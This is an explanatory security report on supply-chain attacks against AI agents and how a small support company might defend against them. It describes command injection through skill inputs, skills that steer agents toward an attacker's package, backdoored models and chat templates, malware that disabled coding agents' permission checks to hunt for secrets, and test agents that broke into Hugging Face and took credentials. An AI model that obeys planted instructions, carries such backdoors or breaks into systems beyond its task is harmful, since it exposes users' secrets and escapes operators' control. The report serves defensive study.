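In 95 of those 97, the cause was the agent's access to a shell, the program that interprets commands typed in a terminal, rather than the skill's own code. Suppose a travel skill needs a city name, and the agent takes it from an email where the name contains a hidden command. The agent copies the name into the line that starts the skill. The shell runs any commands inside that line first, so the attacker's command runs before the skill starts. A manual review had found no exploitable mistake in 56 of the 97 skills.

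When the 97 cases were repeated with the shell, the attacker's command ran in 92. Replacing the shell with a tool that starts one named program and passes it a list of values as plain text reduced that number to 10, all of them skills with a confirmed mistake in their own code.

The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, so 48.5% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would run such a command. In a smaller trial, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code, even when the planted text included an instruction to pass them on unchanged. The comparison between the two tools should be more reliable, because both were tested with the same model and a shell treats a hidden command the same way whichever model wrote the line.

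Relying on the model to clean up its input is risky. GPT-4o-mini tended to rewrite a suspicious city name, but it copied web addresses and dates exactly, since changing them would normally be a mistake. An explicit instruction in the hostile text could also stop the model from rewriting suspicious content.

Without the shell, skills whose instructions chain several commands together would stop working until someone rewrote them. Removing the shell also does little against a malicious skill, because the skill's script is a program that the agent is supposed to start. The company therefore has to limit what that program can access.

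### Permissions and isolation

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. The calendar skill needs to see free times and create appointments, but it doesn't need access to the company's files, the database of support conversations or the keys for AI models. The company can give it a calendar key that allows only those two actions, so that a thief who steals the key can't use it to send email.

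Such limits are harder to apply to a skill's instructions than to its scripts. The operating system can stop a script from opening a file, but if SKILL.md tells the agent to open the file, the agent may do so with its own tools and permissions. The email skill that secretly copied messages to an attacker worked this way. The limits therefore have to apply to the whole agent while the skill is in its context. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) argues for treating the agent itself as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

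For the support assistant, this could mean a separate agent that handles only bookings and whose only tool is the calendar. The main assistant would send it a request such as "find a free half hour on Tuesday" and receive a list of times. A malicious calendar skill could still return false times or hostile text, but it could not read the support database. The main assistant's software should accept only dates and times in reply. The company would have to build and maintain two agents, and each booking would take a little longer.

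Many skills need a combination of permissions that is dangerous in itself. Li and colleagues examined 264 of the skills with confirmed mistakes and found that 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code. This is normal for a skill that logs in to an online service, but it lets one malicious command read the secret and send it out. A rule against combining the two would break many of these skills. Using a key with narrow permissions lets the skill keep working and makes a theft less serious.

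Running the agent in a container or virtual machine isolates it from the rest of the computer. This would have limited the damage from ClawHavoc if the agent installed the fake helper program, because the browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets would have been outside. It would not have helped users who ran the program themselves on their ordinary desktop. Starting a new container for each session would also remove changes like the hook that project-init added to Claude Code's settings, unless the settings were in a folder shared with the rest of the machine.

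A coding agent is less useful without the developer's files, so developers tend to share folders and keys with the container, where a malicious skill can reach them. The barriers can also fail. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, including a way to bypass Gemini CLI's restrictions on what it could run, which allowed credential theft. All three companies released mitigations.

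Restrictions that skill authors write themselves may be weaker still. Four of the skills that Li and colleagues tested in isolation had such a restriction, such as a limit on what submitted code could do. The researchers got past all four, but needed an input designed for each one. A similar restriction stopped the simpler attack in the live test.

### Outbound limits and user confirmation

Li and colleagues' comparison of tools did not test outbound limits, so the argument for them is based mainly on how known attacks worked. Allowing the booking agent to connect only to the calendar service would protect keys from a malicious skill, as it does from a malicious package. It would also stop the agent from downloading ClawHavoc's malware or fetching new instructions from a page like AIR's.

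An attacker can still use a service that the company allows, as Lark Agent did by connecting its users to the attacker's workspace, so the company would also have to control which account the agent uses there. A short list of approved addresses would block much of the work of an agent that does research on the open web. The company could instead withhold all secrets from such an agent.

Asking a person to approve an action can stop an attack that no technical limit covers. The request must come from the software around the model, because a malicious skill can tell the model not to ask. The request must also show what the action will do. For the email skill, that means listing every recipient, including hidden ones, because "Send this email?" would not reveal the attack.

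People can still approve harmful requests. Users followed ClawHavoc's instructions and installed the malware themselves, so many would probably have clicked "yes" if an agent had asked to install it for them. A user who approves dozens of routine requests a day is also likely to stop reading them.

Confirmation also takes time. If the support assistant made 200 bookings a day and each approval took ten seconds, staff would spend more than half an hour a day on approvals, and customers who wrote at night would have to wait until morning. The company could let ordinary bookings through and require approval only for actions the assistant should rarely take, such as inviting someone other than the customer or staff, installing a program, or changing its own settings.

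## Attacks that involve more than one layer

The support company downloads its model, routing library and calendar skill separately, but one kind of component often brings in another. For example, a skill for Alibaba Cloud on skills.sh has a setup script that installs an npm package, which then runs as an OpenClaw plugin. Snyk's scanner gave the skill a medium-severity warning because the package can change how the agent behaves, but the warning is not evidence that the skill is malicious. Attackers and researchers have built attacks from similar combinations, and some are hard to classify as attacks on weights, dependencies or skills.

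### A skill that recommends an attacker's package

In slopsquatting, an attacker has to wait for a model to invent a package name. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes Dependency Steering, an attack in which the attacker chooses the name, registers the package, and publishes a skill that looks like ordinary programming guidance. When a user with that skill asks a coding agent for harmless code, the agent is more likely to use the attacker's package.

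The researchers invented a package called awesome_request and tested it on programming tasks that would normally use a well-known library for web requests. They had a language model write a passage in the style of a company security policy, add it to an ordinary skill and improve it over ten rounds. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code imported the package, listed it as a dependency or gave a command to install it. For comparison, they tried a skill that simply recommended the package. The ranges below cover four sets of prompts.

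| Model | Simple recommendation | Optimised skill |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 5–19% | 21–36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–13% | 39–79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15–67% | 32–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10–63% | 52–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17–88% | 62–100% |

Every model was easier to steer on prompts written by another model than on real questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. The 32-billion-parameter model used the package in at least 97% of its answers to the model-written prompts, but in 62% to 64% for the real questions. All five models are open-weight and well over a year old, so the rates may not apply to current commercial agents.

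The rates are also close to a worst case, because the researchers optimised the skill only for success and let it name the package openly. When they removed or heavily obscured the name, the success rate fell to zero. A reviewer who looks up every package a skill mentions therefore has a good chance of noticing the attack, although a simple text search could miss a lightly disguised name.

Automated scanners did worse. Snyk's red-teaming tool and SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs each skill in isolation, flagged the skills made for all five models. One other tool rated them low risk, and the remaining five checks found nothing. The researchers then revised one skill in response to the warnings. Snyk's tool no longer reported a problem, and SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious, but the skill's success rate fell from 90% to 66%.

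In this attack, the skill contains an instruction for the language model, and the package contains the code that a language runtime would execute. The study measured only whether the model wrote the package's name, not whether anyone installed it. As with slopsquatting, a company can stop the attack before the package is installed by letting its agents install only packages on an approved list.

### A backdoored model inside a skill

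Some skills include a small model, for instance to sort documents by type. *BadSkill* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor in such a model. The paper's skill first turns the user's request into a list of settings, which the bundled model scores between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the skill does its advertised job. Otherwise, it runs a hidden payload.

The trigger is a combination of settings that each look normal. For a booking skill, it might be a 45-minute call on a Friday with no reminder. The researchers also trained the model on near misses, such as the same call with a reminder, so that it would react only to the full combination.

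The experiment covered eight models, with 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters, in a simulation of OpenClaw. The payload only wrote a marker file. On average, it ran on 97.5% to 99.5% of the requests that contained the trigger, depending on the model. With 3% of the training examples poisoned, the attack still worked 91.7% of the time. It was not always well hidden. In the worst case, about 24 of the 571 requests without the full trigger set off the payload by mistake, which lowered accuracy on those 571 requests by 4.2 percentage points.

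The weights determine when the attack happens, but the skill's code contains the payload and the choice between the two paths. Tie and colleagues argue that inspecting the source code reveals little about the malicious rule. This is true of the trigger, but a careful reader could still see that the skill has a second path and find out what it does, unless the attacker had disguised the payload as a normal feature. The model's size is also a clue, because even the smallest one would take up about a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, which is a lot for a skill that books calls.

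A scanner for backdoored language models might not help, because the researchers replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs a score. BAIT, for example, looks for text that stays the same across prompts, so it would have nothing to examine. Restricting the skill's access is more dependable, because the payload can't do harm without the necessary access, whatever triggers it.

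### Instructions in a model's chat template

The Mir2k attacker made models print a harmful command by changing their chat templates. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned during training.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a template can also contain a trigger. Their modified template checks the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's instructions. Otherwise, the model receives the same prompt as it would from the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

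The researchers tested 18 open-weight models. When the attacker instructed the models to give subtly wrong answers, their average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the attacker instructed them to include a web address the attacker controlled, they did so in 90% of cases for plain text, 81% for a hidden comment and 67% for encoded text. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80%, which excludes the encoded version.

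The attack also worked on agents. In all four triggered purchase trials, a web-browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the order normally. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases, and a third model did so in 19%. A defence that marks outside material as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the attacker's text was among the system's own instructions. Another defence, tested on a different benchmark, cut one model's rate from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

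Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the researchers' poisoned files. Isolating the template does not help either, because it runs only ordinary formatting commands. The harm occurs only when the language model follows the text that the template added.

The most direct defence is to compare the template with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because many people change templates for good reasons, and a comparison would flag every changed template. The support company has only one model to check, so this objection matters less in its case, and it could use the developer's template instead.

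A registry may also be able to review every template by hand. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in the GGUF format, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks. The registry could then flag only templates that nobody had reviewed.

Signatures are less useful here than for original models. Developers usually release the full-size weights and other people convert them to GGUF, so the developer's signature does not cover the file that users download. Using safetensors does not avoid the problem, because the template normally comes with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *BadTemplate* (2026) studied a similar attack on six open and three closed models.

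### Packages that extend, install or use an agent

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two MemTensor packages: a Python library on PyPI and an npm package that OpenClaw loads as a plugin to store and recall information. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, describes the affected project, MemOS, as an open-source memory system for language models and agents.

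According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the malware in the plugin started with the agent's gateway (the program that handles its connections) and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. In the Python library, it started when a program loaded the library. It searched for cloud credentials, publishing tokens and other keys, including those for Hugging Face.

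During a recall, the plugin also passed the user's message to the malware. If the support assistant had used this plugin, the malware would have received customers' questions. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) treats this as a leak of sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, but the reported targets are credentials, and the malware's access to a message does not prove that it sent the whole message out.

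In both cases the payload was an ordinary program that could run without a language model following any instructions. 林 calls the attack the first supply-chain worm aimed at the memory infrastructure of AI agents, but the memory software delivered the malware, and neither account describes any change to what agents remembered. The malware could copy itself into other packages, but 林 reported on 26 September that nobody had seen it spread.

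Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the malware, because it ran during the agent's normal work. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have, since security companies reported the malicious versions the same day. Pinning versions would also have worked, as long as someone reviewed every update. The three malicious plugin releases alternated with two clean ones, so a team that checked version 0.1.22 but updated to 0.1.23 without checking it would have installed the malware.

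The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, used a software package to install an AI agent. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Upsun's *Weekly AI Review* (2026), an install script in this version quietly installed the latest version of the agent OpenClaw. People or automated systems downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's maintainers withdrew it. Upsun also gives 4,000 as the number of affected machines, which is probably too high.

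OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so a scan for known malware would have given no reason to flag it. It runs in the background, restarts with the computer and can execute commands. Upsun says the attack planted a "foothold" on every machine that installed the update. That may be an overstatement, because an attacker would still need a way to give the new agent instructions, such as a malicious skill, and Upsun reports no such step. The known harm came from the package's install script, which npm ran without using a language model.

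The company StepSecurity noticed within minutes that someone had published the release by hand, outside Cline's automated pipeline, and that it had no build attestation. An installer would have stopped the attack if it had required an attestation, waited a day before accepting new releases, or not run install scripts.

The attacker may have obtained the token through a prompt-injection flaw in the AI system Cline used to sort bug reports. Until 9 February, that flaw could have let an outsider compromise a release. Upsun mentions the flaw as background but does not establish that the attacker used it.

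The attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, used agents that were already on the victims' machines. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm. An install script looked for AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, turned off their permission checks, and prompted them to search the computer for files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it collected to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

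The package carried both the script and the request. The JavaScript runtime ran the script, and the victim's own AI tool, which nobody had tampered with, interpreted the request. A scanner looking for code that searches known locations for secrets could therefore have missed part of the attack. The AI tool might have refused the request, but a company cannot depend on that. Blocking install scripts would have stopped the attack before it reached the AI tool. Blocking unfamiliar web addresses would have helped less, since most developers need access to GitHub.

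### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which appeared before anyone had connected the agents with OpenAI, traces the entry to a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that processed it to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers. From there, the agents took credentials for cloud services and internal systems.

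The attack on Hugging Face was not a supply-chain attack in the sense used here, because Hugging Face processed the dataset automatically, much as the support assistant processes a hostile email, rather than choosing to install it. It would have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users if the agents had altered a model or package that those users download. OpenAI reports that the agents changed a private source-code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. The proposal was closed without anyone merging or releasing the change.

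Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications, and that its published packages and container images were "verified clean". The second statement is stronger because sound verification would rule out malicious code in those packages and images at the time. The disclosure does not explain how Hugging Face checked them.

The statement about models depends on how much the investigators could see. An ordinary upload leaves a record because it creates a new revision of the model's repository. An intruder with access to the underlying storage might be able to change a file without leaving a record, though nobody has reported that this happened. The disclosure came out three days after the last known activity, while parts of the investigation were still under way. OpenAI's later account of the unmerged change is consistent with the disclosure,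 but it is not an independent check because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.

The finding also does not cover what someone might do later with stolen credentials. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the credentials it knew about and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI says one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. Anyone holding such a credential could upload an altered model under a real user's name.

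The support company can partly check this itself. If it had recorded its model's hash before July, it could download the same revision again and compare the hashes.

### A rule for classifying mixed cases

One workable rule is to classify an attack by the first component the victim accepted that contained the attacker's material. The analyst then lists, in order, whatever interpreted that material until the harm occurred.

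| Case | Class | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency Steering | Skill | Language model, then language runtime |
| BadSkill | Skill | Bundled model, then language runtime |
| Chat-template backdoor | Model download | Template software, then language model |
| MemTensor | Package | Language runtime, then operating system |
| Cline | Package | npm's installer |
| Nx | Package | Language runtime, then the victim's own AI tool |
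| Fake Privacy Filter | Model download | Language runtime |

An attack's class shows where the victim could first have checked or refused the attacker's material, and its interpreters show what kind of harmful content to look for. The class alone can mislead a reviewer. For example, the fake Privacy Filter and a chat-template backdoor are both model downloads, but the reviewer has to recognise a malicious script in the first and a suspicious instruction to the model in the second.

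The rule is arbitrary in several places. One is the starting point, which depends on who counts as the victim. LiteLLM's users received a malicious package in March, after its developers had run a hijacked security scanner. If prompt injection did supply the token for the Cline attack, the attack reached Cline's developers through a hostile message and its users through a package.

Some components also belong to two layers. MemTensor's plugin is both an npm package and an agent extension. The table lists it as a package because it was delivered through npm, and the delivery channel determines whether a lock file or build attestation could have protected the user. Distributing the same code through ClawHub would have counted as an attack on the plugin layer, even though the code would do the same thing once running.

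Packaging also affects how BadSkill is classified. If a harmless skill used a backdoored model that the user had downloaded separately, the attack would fall under model downloads instead. Under the rule, everything in a model's repository, including scripts and templates, is part of the model download, even if the weights are untouched.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by sorting threats by whether they affect the agent's reasoning, its actions or its communication with others, regardless of how a component was packaged. However, this splits malicious skills between two classes, with hostile instructions under reasoning and harmful code under actions. Dependency Steering would belong to both, because it changes which package the agent chooses and then relies on that package's code to do the damage.

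## Whether the layers need different defences

The support company has three kinds of download to protect and probably no full-time security staff. If the same defences worked equally well for weights, packages and skills, the company could set them up once. The argument for separate defences has four premises:

1. A defence either recognises a bad component or limits what it can do.
2. A malicious package's payload is code that a language runtime executes, but a malicious skill's payload can be plain text that a language model obeys.
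3. Tools that recognise malicious code do not reliably recognise malicious text, and the reverse is also true.
4. A company has to contain the harm at different points. For packages and model files, it can act when it installs or loads them. For skills, it has to act on the agent's tool calls.

If all four are true, skills need different defences from weights and dependencies.

Unit 42 comes close to this conclusion. It says the threat model for agent skills "differs from previously established ecosystems like npm or PyPI", because a malicious skill can misuse the agent's access, including its logged-in accounts, without exploiting a software flaw. Yang and colleagues compare how skills are distributed to browser extensions and package registries, but they still want "a dedicated security auditing pipeline" for skills.

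Snyk's *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown* puts more weight on the similarity. It says that skills present "identical risks" to npm packages, made worse by the agent's access, and that companies should manage both with the same rigour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline".

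In practice, the two sides give similar advice. Unit 42 recommends checking who published a skill, reading its files line by line and watching its network connections, all of which would also suit an npm package. The six agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection and a permission check on every action. Snyk, which sells security tools for software that follows prompts, says that ordinary security tools were not designed for such software.

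### Defences that work on any file

A lock file does not fit the first premise. It only ensures that the installer gets the files the company approved earlier. It does not judge whether a version of LiteLLM is harmful or restrict what LiteLLM does once running. Signatures and waiting periods also work without recognising or limiting malware.

The premise could hold if a lock file counts as "recognising" any file other than the approved one, but then the conclusion no longer follows, because a hash works the same way on weights, a package or a SKILL.md file. Chu compares a poisoned skill registry to an attack on PyPI, but adds that its effects on the agent's behaviour are "invisible to dependency-hash verification". This is true, but a hash doesn't reveal the effects of a package's code either.

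Skills are less well protected in practice because their registries are newer. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft guide from a security non-profit, says skill registries mostly lack the provenance controls of mature package registries. Its remedies include signatures, hash pinning, inventories and public logs of every change to a registry. Most of its ten main remedies would also apply to software packages with little change.

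The first premise therefore needs a third kind of defence, one that controls which version reaches the company. This defence can be the same at every layer, although skill registries don't yet support it as well as the other registries do.

### Ordinary malware in most known skills

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence against treating skills as a special case. Most of the real malicious skills they collected used a fake prerequisite to install an ordinary program. They describe most of this sample as "supply-chain abuse translated into the skill setting, not a new class of attack". If that is right, a company's existing defences might be enough for now.

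Blocking unknown programs would stop another ClawHavoc, but that is a general defence against malware. Defences designed for packages would do less. A program that a user downloads by following a skill's instructions does not go through a package installer, so it would not appear in a lock file.

Waiting before installing new releases also works less well for skills at present, because it depends on how quickly other people find the attack. The altered Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for weeks, while researchers caught the same attacker's PyPI packages within hours.

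The known cases may also make text-only attacks look rarer than they are. Guo and colleagues started from public reports, and a skill that installs a known password stealer is easier to notice than one that gives biased advice. Two of the five skills in Unit 42's report, the finance adviser with referral links and the shared cryptocurrency wallet, made money without installing malware. These two show that criminals already use such attacks, but five skills are too few to estimate how common the attacks are.

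OWASP, by contrast, overstates how often malicious skills combine malicious code with malicious instructions. It says Snyk's February audit found both in 100% of malicious skills, but Snyk found prompt injection in slightly fewer, even though it defined the term broadly.

Text instructions can make an agent do much of what malware does. Guo and colleagues confirmed 88.2% of the instruction attacks that told an agent to do something malware typically does, such as steal files or open a reverse shell, and 72.0% of those that tried to change the agent's role, rules or answers. Both rates include attacks that the agent refused.

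Ordinary code can have different effects in a skill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found 1,371 accidental flaws that exposed passwords or keys in a sample of 17,022 skills. In 1,007 of them (73.5%), the skill's author had left in a line that printed the secret, usually for debugging. In most programs, that line would write the secret to a screen or a log, but agent software commonly passes a script's output to the language model, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to ask for the secret.

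The second premise is therefore true as worded, since a skill's payload *can* be text, but it doesn't follow that most attacks on skills work that way. Text payloads are also not unique to skills, since the malicious Nx package included a request for the victim's own AI tool to carry out.

### Scanners that read code and text together

Package scanners and prompt-injection detectors did badly on skills because, in Guo and colleagues' words, each kind of tool "reads only one half of a hybrid artifact".

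Chen and colleagues report something similar for leaked credentials. In 76.3% of their cases, a reviewer had to read the skill's description and code together to recognise the leak. This is partly because they defined a leak as sending a credential somewhere that the skill's stated purpose neither mentions nor requires. The definition is still sensible, and a scanner that reads only code cannot apply it.

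However, some scanners handle both code and text. Sentry's scanner caught nearly all the attacks of every type in Guo and colleagues' test. OWASP's statement that scanners for traditional code are "ineffective against agent skills" is also too strong, even for simple tools. OWASP itself cites a pattern-matching scanner that caught three of four malicious samples and missed the one written entirely in plain language.

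The third premise is therefore true of many existing tools, but may not stay so. A company could use one scanner based on a language model to check both its packages and its skills. Guo and colleagues tested package scanners on skills but not skill scanners on packages, so their results do not show how well this would work. Sentry's scanner also raises many false alarms, and a company that ran it on hundreds of dependencies might get more alerts than it could read.

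Purpose matters when judging packages too. Reading almost every file in a project was reasonable for Trivy, a security scanner, but would be alarming in a date library. However, a malicious package usually has to do something its purpose does not explain, such as collecting passwords, whereas a malicious financial-advice skill may only have to recommend one bank over another, which such a skill is expected to do.

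### Limits on network access and tool calls

All the layers benefit from isolation and limits on outbound traffic. A malicious pickle file, package or skill, or a backdoored agent, can steal a password only if it can read the password and send it somewhere. This is the main objection to the fourth premise, and it is largely correct.

The same limit covers less of what an agent does, though. As Snyk points out, an agent can send data out by writing an email or posting to a service the company uses.

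Because a skill shares its agent's permissions, some researchers have tried to give each skill its own. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* defines a capability as a resource, such as a folder, paired with a level of access, such as reading. The skill's author declares which capabilities the skill needs, and the sandbox (an isolated environment) blocks any action that requires more.

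The weakness is that a malicious author also writes the declaration. A company that lets an email skill send messages has also allowed it to send a hidden copy to an attacker. *SkillScope* (2026) tries to close this gap by checking whether the user's current task permits each action and whether the action is necessary. If a user asks the agent to email one colleague, a hidden second recipient is not necessary. But the software has to determine what the task requires, so it faces much the same problem as a scanner.

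*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a permission system helps. The system controls both what a skill adds to the model's context and what it causes the agent to do. Each skill comes with a list of permissions. When the agent calls a tool, the system allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. For shell commands, a small separate agent first works out what access the command and any scripts would need.

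In tests with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI on attacks from *Skill-Inject*, SkillGuard reduced the success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for malicious instructions that blended in with the skill's normal work, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. With SkillGuard, the agents used 24.7% more tokens on average, and Codex completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

These results support checking tool calls, but a company could not rely on the checks alone because about one attack in five still succeeded. Pan and colleagues think finer permissions would help, especially lists of exactly what a skill may do with its riskiest permissions. They also report that their permission categories covered 99.93% of the protected resources in 1,260 real skills. This shows that the system can describe what skills use, but it doesn't show whether the system can tell good uses from bad ones.

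The fourth premise is therefore right that skills need checks on tool calls, but wrong if it means that these checks can replace isolation and outbound limits. The company should use the same isolation and outbound limits at every layer, and add the checks wherever a model decides what to do. That includes models with backdoors, which are in the argument's other group.

### Why backdoored weights resemble skills

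Malicious code in a model file, like malicious code in a package, runs regardless of what the model outputs. A backdoor in the weights takes effect later, when the model generates its output.

When an agent runs on a backdoored model, the model's output can be a tool call, as it can after the agent reads a malicious skill. *SilentCall* (2026), which describes the backdoor that stays inactive until a chosen year, also describes how users might check every call at first, then let the agent approve its own calls after a run of good results, and finally read only its summaries. The same habit could let a malicious skill go unnoticed.

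*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that existing defences failed against backdoored agents because they examined inputs and outputs separately. It argues that "whether an action is malicious is rarely determined by the action alone" and also depends on the user's goal and what happened earlier. Guo and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for scanners' failures on skills. Because the two teams studied different attacks, their agreement makes the resemblance between backdoored weights and malicious skills more convincing.

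Despite the resemblance, people can read a SKILL.md file but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* overstates the difficulty when it calls a hidden rule in the weights "indistinguishable from any other capability until the triggering context appears", since some scanners have found triggers in advance. Still, searching a model for an unknown trigger is far harder than reading a short skill.

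A backdoor in the model also limits what can check the agent's actions. If a company suspects a skill, it can use the agent's own model to judge each tool call in a fresh conversation that does not include the skill, but if it suspects the model, it needs ordinary software or a different model.

Grouping all weights with dependencies is therefore a mistake. Code in model files belongs with packages, but for the purpose of limiting damage, trained-in backdoors belong with skills. A skill's scripts also belong with packages, so a single skill may need both sets of defences.

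### What recovery involves

The four premises leave out recovery, even though a company may discover an attack only after it has succeeded. The table includes recovery alongside the other differences.

| Payload | Interpreter | When it takes effect | Detection | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file | File loader or language runtime | On loading | Refuse file formats that run code, scan the rest | Load the file on an isolated machine without secrets | Rebuild the machine, replace keys, get a clean copy |
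| Trained-in backdoor | The model's own arithmetic | When the trigger appears | Search for triggers, with limited success | Restrict the agent's tools and check its calls | Replace the model and any versions trained from it |
| Package | Language runtime | On installation, at start-up or on a later call | Scan the code, wait for other people to find malware | Separate build machines, few keys, limited outbound traffic | Rebuild the machine, replace keys, install a clean version |
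| Skill | Language model, language runtime or both | During a task, or in later sessions if it changed the agent's files | Read or scan the text and code together | Isolate scripts, restrict the whole agent's tools and check its calls | Remove the skill, restore memory and settings, replace keys |

Instructions planted by a malicious skill can remain after the company removes the skill. OWASP warns that attackers can write them into SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's identity, or into MEMORY.md, which stores what the agent remembers. Package malware can also leave a backdoor program behind, which a malware scanner might recognise. But an instruction to send reports to a certain address may look like something the owner wrote.

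*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends monitoring these files for unauthorised changes and says companies could start now, at little cost. This should work well for settings and identity files, which rarely change. It would be less useful for a memory file that the agent updates every day, because most alerts would be about normal entries. A company could instead keep dated copies of the memory and restore one from before it installed the skill.

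Removing a malicious skill from a registry may not remove every copy, because people share skills by copying whole repositories. Chen and colleagues found that secrets deleted from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies. One malicious payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 different skill names, so blocking only the original name would have missed most of the copies.

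Replacing a backdoored model is more reliable than repairing it, because further training on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place. *Malice in Agentland* adds that rewarding an agent for completing its tasks is unlikely to help either, because a backdoored agent usually completes them. Such training could even reinforce the backdoor. If the company had fine-tuned the model on its own support records, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy.

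### What the support company should do first

A small team should start with measures that work against several kinds of attack, including ones that nobody has recognised yet. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a short list of advice on agents that also begins with limiting their permissions. For the support assistant, a sensible order is:

1. Limit what the assistant can reach. This means a separate booking agent, a calendar key with narrow permissions, no shell and a short list of approved addresses. These limits would reduce the damage from a bad package, model or skill.
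2. Keep production keys off developers' laptops. Both ClawHavoc and the March attack on LiteLLM threatened personal computers. This step costs little and protects the company even if a developer installs something careless.
3. Pin every download and delay updates. The company needs a lock file for its packages, an exact revision of the model and a reviewed copy of the skill. It can wait a week before accepting ordinary updates and review urgent security fixes sooner.
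4. Write the calendar skill itself. Booking a call needs only a page of instructions and a simple connection to the calendar service. This removes one outside supplier altogether, which the company could not easily do for the model or LiteLLM.
5. List every key and decide who will replace it after an attack. Uncancelled keys led to both LiteLLM compromises. OWASP's checklist for a malicious skill also includes isolating the affected agents, looking for signs that the attack has spread and telling the registry.
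6. Check the model when downloading it. The company should get a safetensors version from the developer's own account, verify the signature if there is one and compare the chat template with the official one. It has to repeat this only when it changes models.
7. Add scanners if there is time. A skill scanner is worth running if the company installs other people's skills. Searching the model for hidden triggers can wait, because no public report has confirmed a real attack of that kind and the first step already limits what a backdoored model could do.

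The six agencies' guidance gives an invented example very close to this assistant. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier. It gives the component broad access at start-up and does not check that access again. An attacker who takes over the component can then use account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

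The support company could make the same mistake if it approved the booking agent's permissions once and later gave it more tools. The software should check each request when the agent makes it, and the booking agent should have no route to the billing system. If the company later lets the assistant issue refunds, a person should approve them, or at least those above a small amount.

OpenClaw needs one more precaution because, according to Snyk, it loads any change to its skill folders during a session. A reviewed skill could therefore change while the assistant is talking to customers. Making the folders read-only for the agent would prevent it from changing them, even if a hostile email or another skill contained instructions to do so.

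Using trusted suppliers is sound advice, but it gives limited protection. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which recommends "using Skills only from trusted sources". The same page notes that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official", and that enforcement depends on the marketplace. LiteLLM was also a trusted source, yet its own release system published malware in October.

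Access limits would not stop a backdoored model or a biased skill from making the assistant give customers wrong answers, because neither would need to open a file or contact an unusual address. Staff could read a random sample of conversations each week, though they would probably miss a rare fault. For a support desk, a few wrong answers are usually less serious than a stolen customer database, so this check can come later. A company whose assistant gives financial or medical advice should do it from the start.
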